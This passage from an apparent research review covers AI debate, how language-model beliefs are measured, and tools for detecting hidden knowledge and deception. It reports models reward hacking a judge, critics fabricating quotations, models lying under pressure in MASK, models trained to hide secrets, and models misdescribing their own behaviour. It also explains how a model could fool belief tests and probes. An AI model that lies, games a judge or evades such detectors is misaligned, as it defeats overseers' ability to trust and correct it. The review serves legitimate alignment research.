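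Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy in experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, since a consultant allowed to choose its answer might have defended the right one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general view of their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

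Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above a coin toss. With a consultant, accuracy did not clearly change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups that voted after reading the debate did better, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, but discussing the question after the debate produced no further gain.

The results for language models as judges were mixed.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
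|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven because most of these models already had the right answers, so a persuasive falsehood could lower their accuracy more. Carro and colleagues also told models to start from a true or a false general view, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but three other large models showed no clear change.

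Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed an answer, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy, scored out of 100, with equal weight given to recognising right and wrong answers.

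| Debater and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

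Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of the cases it judged correctly under consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those in debates. This explanation is tentative because it rests on five pairs. The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

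### Training against a critic

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on answers from a model trained to persuade it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

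When the model was rewarded for convincing the judge without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the right answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This is more useful than the higher peak because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

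The critic didn't become an honest adviser. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question.

In another experiment, a critic earned reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. This critic improved only slowly, although a critic rewarded for classifying the answers itself learned to do so accurately. A model that can tell which answers are right may therefore still have trouble convincing a weak judge.

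Success in such a debate is evidence that an answer is true, but it is weaker evidence of what a debater believes. Kenton and colleagues also instructed the model to give wrong answers. After training, the model still reached about the same peak accuracy as before, because it was easier to win with correct answers. Carro and colleagues had copies of one model defend both statements, so the speeches can't all have matched its beliefs.

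Checking an answer encourages honesty only if the answerer's belief is true. If a student makes a mistake in division and concludes that 8,051 is prime, she will fail any check if she answers honestly and pass if she lies.

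## Do language models hold beliefs that can be measured?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) proposes a more direct test of belief than debate, which doesn't show what a language model believes, if it believes anything. The test is in the spirit of the interpretationist view that beliefs are whatever best explains an agent's behaviour. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient is ill, one hidden number should predict the probability it states, whether it recommends a medical test, and which bets on the illness it accepts.

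A single choice can't reveal this number, because the same choice fits different beliefs if we assume different losses, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out. Smolin and Wilder therefore asked about each case in 16 ways.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile described a 70-year-old man of normal weight who reported neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. In the second domain, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the few who are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two versions of a social-science survey experiment and judged whether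 the first would produce a higher average result.

Three of the questions asked how likely the event was. The model answered one with a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One was simply whether to screen the patient, or the equivalent in the other domains. The remaining 12 used four thresholds, each worded in three ways.

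| Wording | Kidney question with a threshold of 20% |
|---|---|
| Probability | Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
| Costs of error | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |

An agent that cares only about the average payoff should say "yes" to all three when its credence is above 20%, and "no" to all three when it is below.

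Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. They assume that, once *z* is fixed, only chance makes the answers vary. For each yes-or-no question, the probability *p* of a "yes" satisfies

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *α* + *β* ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)],

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to that question and *β* is positive. The stated probabilities scatter around *z* itself, so *z* is on the same scale as an ordinary credence.

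The constant *β* measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Suppose a model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when *z* is 20%. If *β* is 1, its chance of saying "yes" rises from 31% when *z* is 10% to 73% when *z* is 40%. If *β* is 5, it rises from 2% to 99%.

In this formula, a higher *z* can only make a "yes" more likely. The test needs this restriction because, with enough freedom in how answers depend on *z*, a single number could encode any behaviour.

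### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, including the small Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the constants separately for each model and domain, and set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. On those cases, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing would give 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and explained about 60–90% of the variance in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible formula detectably improved the predictions.

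The scores cover only cases in which all 16 answers followed the required format. This excluded few cases for most models, but 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases.

In a harder version of the test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three wordings, or two of the three domains, and predicted answers for the remaining one. They could no longer fit a separate threshold to each question, so they used the one the instructions implied. For the most capable models, concordance was still close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60–80% of the variance. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

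Asking a model once is easier than asking it 16 times, and in the best models a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. In weaker models, the stated probability predicted the other answers noticeably less well.

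Weaker models also showed framing effects, meaning that their decisions depended on which of the equivalent wordings they saw. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under the matching threshold rule. A model might put the chance of disease at 30% and screen the patient under the 20% rule, but decline the equivalent bet, which gains 4 points or loses 1. Taken at face value, the first decision implies a credence above 20% and the second implies one below 20%.

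If the model is always this cautious about bets, we can still predict both decisions from one number by setting a higher threshold for the bet. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. The framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

### A belief of the model or of one conversation?

Many copies of a language model, all with the same weights, can run at once on different texts. Philosophers use the term "instance" for a copy together with the text it is processing. Instances given the same question can also diverge, because each samples its own reasoning.

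To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without yet asking for a probability. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability, which gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

For a typical case, about half of the variance in the model's reported probabilities came from differences in the reasoning it sampled. If its reports on one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, holding the reasoning constant would reduce that to about 7.

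In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 questions after each piece. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict those given after another. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same piece.

The instances resemble the two students who know the same arithmetic but try the divisors of 8,051 in different orders. They share the knowledge in the weights but can reach different beliefs because each has done different work so far. A developer who wants to know how a model usually judges kidney patients should average over many runs. Someone supervising an agent that is about to act needs to know what that instance believes, and a fresh copy could give a misleading answer.

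This experiment covered only two models, neither among the strongest, so it doesn't show whether more capable models vary as much. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when researchers repeated questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. The frontier models' consistency is compatible with the variation in the first experiment, since a model's stated probability can move from 20% to 35% without an outright contradiction. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) separates the hypothesis that a model is coherent across conversations from the weaker hypothesis that it is coherent within a single chat.

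### Decisions that contain more than the report

Other experiments have found that models' stated probabilities do not match their actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reported probability that a patient is ill contains all the information the model uses in its decision. If it does, the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill once we know the reported probability.

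The study tested GPT-5 Thinking (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for heart disease and diabetes, and children who had a fever or were crying. For each of 200 cases per task, each model stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models repeated this five times.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To measure how serious the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone, then from the report and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% each for DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning. The averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were not clearly different from zero. By task, the reduction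 ranged from 2% for fever to 16% for heart disease.

A model can fail this test just because it rounds its reports. Suppose its credences that two patients are ill are 26% and 34%, it reports both as 30%, and it diagnoses illness only when its credence is above 30%. It then diagnoses only the second patient, so its decisions carry information that its reports don't. Yet a single belief about each patient explains both the report and the decision.

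This explains much of the apparent conflict with Smolin and Wilder, who treat a stated probability as a noisy measurement of the belief. When they estimated *z* from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models carried little further information about the true outcome, with an average violation below 5% on their measure. That figure can't be compared directly with the 5% or 15% above because the measures differ. Still, both results suggest that capable models' reports are good but incomplete summaries. Wilder is an author of both papers, and the later one builds on the earlier one's conditions.

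Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shifted consistently as the reported probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. Another six combinations were compatible with a weaker version of this requirement, and one, Llama on fever, violated it.

The models did worse on a test of whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model assigns equal probabilities to a patient being over or under 60, and puts his risk of heart disease at 30% if he is over 60 and 10% if he is under. It should then put his overall risk at 20%. The models' errors on questions of this kind were typically much larger than those of a statistical baseline. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not always do well on this one, so a model's probabilities can guide decisions consistently without obeying the laws of probability.

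### Bets on the wrong side

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a larger gap. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, they asked a model how confident it was that a future event would happen, then showed it a market's probability for the event and asked it to bet. A model that is 60% confident should bet against the event if the market's probability is 75%.

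At most 79% of bets in any setting fell on the side that the model's confidence implied, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. An inability to work out how to bet doesn't fully explain this, since all the models except Gemma chose the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin.

The market's probability was new information, so a model might reasonably have revised its estimate. That could explain a smaller bet but not one on the opposite side. If the model raises its estimate from 60% but stays below the market's 75%, it should still bet against the event.

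A model's bets did agree with each other. Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise either the expected value or the expected logarithm of their money, and the correlation between the sides the models chose under the two instructions was around 90%. The bets may therefore have reflected a fairly stable judgement that the confidence questions did not measure.

Another experiment gave the models trivia questions and a search tool to use only if unsure. They generally searched less when they were more confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and nearly absent for Mistral's stated confidence. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent in keeping answers they were confident in and giving up those they were unsure of. The Gemini models did no better than the much smaller open models.

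Better calibration did not reliably come with greater consistency. Across the experiments, consistency correlated with calibration at only 0.17 on average, compared with 0.51 for task performance. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, likewise reports that common confidence measures can look well calibrated while violating the conditions for coherent beliefs.

Consistency also varied with the method of measuring confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.36 for stated confidence and 0.61 when Pal and colleagues measured confidence by sampling repeated answers. The difference may come from the task, because they used sampling only in the user-challenge experiment and didn't use stated confidence there. They think it's plausible that the measures are faulty, and also that the models have no fixed confidence to measure.

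These seven models show the gap, but we can't assume that Smolin and Wilder's strongest models do too. None of the seven is among their nine, and their weaker models also acted inconsistently. But capability can't fully explain the inconsistency, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder gave a model the same evidence with every question, whereas Pal and colleagues added a market price, a search tool or an objection from a user. An objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model may change a confident answer without being incoherent. Running the market experiment on Smolin and Wilder's nine models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models' stated beliefs correlated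 well with the options they selected in a biochemical search.

### When breaking Bayes' rule improves the answer

A model could give consistent answers about a patient and still update its belief incorrectly when a test result arrives. Researchers check this by comparing its new belief with the one Bayes' theorem gives. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of kidney disease, and that protein appears in the urine of 60% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it. If the test finds protein, Bayes' theorem gives a 40% chance of disease, so a model that answers 25% has raised its estimate too little.

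In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models depart from Bayesian updating under several methods of having them take evidence into account. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to make the models follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. They conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so correct calculation from it can lead to a worse answer.

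In the kidney example, suppose the protein appears in 20% of people without the disease. The correct probability for this patient is then 25%, so the model is right about the patient even though it is wrong about how often the protein appears in healthy people. Its stated probabilities violate Bayes' theorem and are therefore inconsistent with each other, but it may still have a usable degree of belief about the patient.

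In a simpler setting, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also found that deviations from Bayes' theorem came mainly from inaccurate starting assumptions. Models that saw flips of a biased coin broadly followed the theorem, but their initial expectations about the coin were off. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that coherence improves with capability.

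Updating can still fail when the evidence is another player's behaviour. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's hand in two-player poker from Llama 3.1 70B, one of Smolin and Wilder's nine models. The beliefs were closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's actions implied together. Smolin and Wilder's test checks whether one number explains a model's answers at a given moment, so it wouldn't detect this error if the model's reports and bets shared it. The evidence on Bayes' theorem concerns how a belief changes, so it doesn't contradict their results.

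### Does prediction establish belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a belief. The state should be accurate where we would expect the model to know the facts, coherent with the model's other beliefs, and uniform, meaning that it represents truth in the same way across subjects. The model must also use the state in producing its behaviour.

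Yamin and colleagues describe their tests as a way to apply the condition about use. Smolin and Wilder's results are also relevant to use, and the predictions that carried over between domains give some support to uniformity. But Smolin and Wilder infer *z* from the model's answers rather than locating it in the activations, so it may not correspond to any single internal state. A model could also have high concordance without being accurate, for example if it consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones.

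Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that the model believes anything. A spreadsheet could convert a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score and recommend screening whenever the score exceeded a threshold. That one number would perfectly predict the spreadsheet's recommendations, but few people would say the spreadsheet believed the patient was ill.

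An interpretationist could reply that the spreadsheet performs only one task. Capable models gave coherent answers across medicine, a game of deception and social science, even to wordings the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula. How much this range matters depends on what one thinks a belief is. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly concludes that consistent answers are evidence of belief only if one accepts question-answering as a measure of belief. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what these models do, which is often all a questioner needs.

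High concordance isn't enough for a questioner who suspects deception. Nothing in the kidney, Werewolf or survey tasks gave a model a reason to conceal its view. Even in the Werewolf cases, the model analysed the game from the position of a player who wasn't a werewolf. A capable model with something to hide could pick a false probability and answer all 16 questions as if it believed it. The estimated *z* would then be the false number, and the concordance could be as high as for an honest model. Yamin and colleagues say their own tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent either.

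## Can an evaluator see a belief that a model does not state?

Smolin and Wilder's questions gave the models no reason to hide their views. To test a model that has a reason, an evaluator can ask about a fact neutrally, ask again in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, and compare the answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 1,500 situations that people wrote for the purpose.

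Each situation involves a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The pressure prompt might ask the model to draft a press statement for an organisation that would like a different figure. Ren and colleagues also ask about the fact three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If these neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate language model reads every reply and records which value the tested model commits to. The tested model has lied if the value it commits to under pressure differs from the one in its neutral answers. Evasive replies, honest mistakes and cases in which the neutral answers disagree don't count as lies.

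Models lied in between 26.6% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive, or had no stable belief, in at least 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation knew more of the facts but tended to lie more often. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by only 12 percentage points. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the figures don't measure how often current models lie.

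It is less clear that the neutral answer should count as the model's belief. Larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, as we would expect if they held stable beliefs about the facts. After GPT-4o replied under pressure, Ren and colleagues also asked it, out of character, whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive replies. But this follow-up question also applies no pressure, so it can't expose a model that misleads people in neutral conversations too.

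The neutral questions can't expose an evaluation simulator either, because evaluators already know facts such as the poverty rate. They would need a question they can't answer themselves, like the one about the diamond in the vault.

The pressured answer is also open to doubt, because the model may treat the situation as fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it guards secret documents under the White House and the President asks, after a breach, whether everything is secure. Gemini assured him that it was, but also described itself snapping to attention with its face a mask of calm. A model that writes stage directions like these may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who plays a liar isn't trying to deceive the audience.

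In this example, the contradiction is not with a neutral answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of MASK prompt, one of which has no neutral questions because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma 3 found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. These questions may have made the models suspicious, so we can't be sure that they doubted the prompt was real while answering the President. A company that uses a model to write press statements will want to know about false ones whether or not the model had such doubts, but a contradiction alone doesn't show that the model meant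 to deceive anyone.

### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

A probe looks for beliefs in the activations, so it doesn't rely on the model's willingness to state them. To train one, a researcher gives the model many statements whose truth is known and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*. She then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

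is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here *w*·*h* means each activation multiplied by its own weight, all added together. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then tries the probe on statements that she didn't use in training.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether language models know facts they don't express. They took about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another model mark every answer right or wrong. They measured how well a model knows a fact by comparing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one scored higher.

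The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it would write the answer or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question and one candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if scores from its activations rank the answers better than any score from its output.

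They asked Gemma 2 9B, for example, which company makes the Volvo B58. That is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Source of the score | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
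| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe did best for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best output-based method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The model's default answer was correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

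The experiment gave the models no motive to hide what they knew. The probe reads a model's activations only after someone has supplied a candidate answer, which the model had failed to produce itself. The result therefore shows that models can recognise more facts than they can recall, much as a person can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 without being able to find the factors of 1,591.

The comparison also favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the output-based methods used the model without further training. The training and test questions covered different facts, so the probe can't simply have memorised the test answers. The researchers tested only models with seven to nine billion weights, because sampling and marking so many answers takes a lot of computation.

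Probes of this kind require training questions whose answers the researcher knows. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that works without known answers. It searches the activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values, as they must if the direction represents truth. Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many other features meet the same condition. If a character in the text comments on each statement, for example, the method may detect the character's opinion. A human evaluator's conclusion would also reverse when the statement is negated, so the method could find a human simulator's answer instead of the model's belief.

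### How much a limited reader can extract

How much an evaluator can learn from a model's activations depends on the evaluator's computing power as well as on the model. Suppose an army intercepts an encrypted order that it thinks is equally likely to mean "attack" or "wait". In classical information theory, the order reveals the enemy's plan, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. But an army that can't break the code learns nothing about the plan from the order.

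Xu and colleagues capture this difference in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They define information relative to a family *V* of readers, such as all linear probes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

X is what the reader sees and Y is what the reader wants to know. H_V(Y) is how uncertain the best reader in the family is about Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is how uncertain the best reader is after seeing X. We measure this uncertainty in bits, as the average of −log₂ of the probability that the reader gave to the true value of Y.

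| Reader of the encrypted order | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot break the code | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always gives the true order a probability of 80% | 1 bit | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Breaks the code | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting the order adds no classical information but increases the usable information. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals classical information.

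A weak probe can miss a belief because, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains, a network may hold a lot of information in a form that a simple probe can't use. Suppose a network marks a statement as true by giving two activations the same sign, and as false by giving them opposite signs, with all four combinations equally common. A linear probe can only add weighted activations, so the best it can do is give every statement a 50% probability of being true. It extracts 0 bits, whereas a probe that can multiply the two activations extracts the full bit.

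A strong probe can indicate a belief that the model doesn't have. When a model has just read "8,051", its activations contain the digits. A probe that could do long division would find the factor 83 and classify the number as composite, even if the model had never computed this.

An evaluator can guard against this by giving the same reader the text alone and measuring how much the activations add. This comparison can still mislead, because the activations may contain unfinished work. Suppose a number's smallest prime factor is 83, and the model has tried every prime up to 79. A probe that reads those results has to try only 83 to find that the number is composite. It will do much better than it would with the text alone, even though the model doesn't yet know the answer.

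### Putting activations into words

Each linear probe answers only one question. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, then writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by further training copies of the models they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions. They trained it on about a million examples, with questions such as what instructions the model had received, whether a review was positive, or which words came before or after the ones that produced the activations.

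Measuring how well an oracle finds a model's secrets requires knowing those secrets in advance. Cywiński and colleagues trained models with known secrets for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Some hint at a word such as "moon" but never say it. Others adapt their answers to the user's gender while denying that they know it, and others follow an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it.

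| Secret | Success rate of the activation oracle | Best earlier method that reads internal states |
|---|---|---|
| The word | 21% | 4% |
| The encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |

The oracle also did better than the earlier internal methods at finding the user's gender. However, an evaluator can use a much simpler method without looking inside the model, by having it continue a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret, but did worse on the third.

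The oracle was wrong about four times in five on the secret words (a 21% success rate). Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express doubt, so it often gives an answer even when it has little evidence for one.

The oracle can also extract a lot of usable information from activations, so it might reconstruct the original text and answer from that, which would reveal nothing about the model's beliefs. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 people. They gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, and asked for a fact such as that person's favourite food. For the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. But the open models gave the right answer over 80% of the time when asked an open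 question, so asking a model works much better when it doesn't withhold what it knows.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make oracles less vague and less prone to invent details. They had another model split reasoning traces in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Training on these questions, together with other changes, raised the average score on their own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They call the gains in capability marginal but found the new oracles considerably easier to use. When they trained oracles for particular tasks, these did no better than simple linear probes.

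They also found a simple way to decide when to trust an oracle. In their version of the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced that much agreement.

Some apparent failures came from how researchers read the answers. The original oracle often answered "no" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the facts, so its accuracy on a test for flattery was 50%. But in a random pair of one flattering and one ordinary case, it leaned more towards "yes" for the flattering one 83% of the time.

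Another method needs no questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both earn a reward when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. AI agents that used these descriptions did better than agents without them at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. By the researchers' measurements, the descriptions also became more informative during training. However, training could reward a description that helps the second model rebuild the activation even if the description isn't true as a person would read it.

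*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Its method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change to an activation would shift the model's output at that point and later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a fixed matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

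When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected it. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety evaluations, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. The removal experiment is better evidence of belief than a list of words because it shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour. It also supports the worry that models treat tests like MASK as fiction.

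In its basic form, the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are hard to interpret in about the first third of the layers. The readings are also lists of words without grammar, so "trick" could mean that the model is planning to trick someone or that it suspects a trick. An evaluator can't learn from individual readings how often the lens would miss a plan or indicate one that isn't there.

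### Asking a model to describe itself

An evaluator could also ask the model to describe its own behaviour, as OpenAI did with confessions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested such descriptions against what models do. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer to a school mathematics problem, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. But when asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models said it wouldn't.

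Zeng and colleagues compare a model's predictions about its own answers with a simple rule that ignores the particular question. If changes to the prompt affect a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no effect. They therefore measure skill by how much the model improves on the rule. Current models have some skill, but much less than they could have, and more capable models are not always better at these predictions.

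Claude Opus 4.7 made a typical mistake when asked how likely it was to use certain built-in functions in a short program. It answered 92%, explaining that this was the usual way to write such a program, but used them in only one of five attempts. Its estimate seems to have been based on what programmers normally do rather than on anything specific to the model.

Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the average skill of models from three families, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question not used in training. But when Zeng and colleagues tested how well training transferred between models, the results did not consistently suggest that models had gained access to their own internal processes. A model may predict its behaviour from clues in the prompt or from general knowledge about language models, so an accurate self-description isn't enough to show that the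 model can inspect its beliefs and report them.

### Testing a detector without knowing the belief

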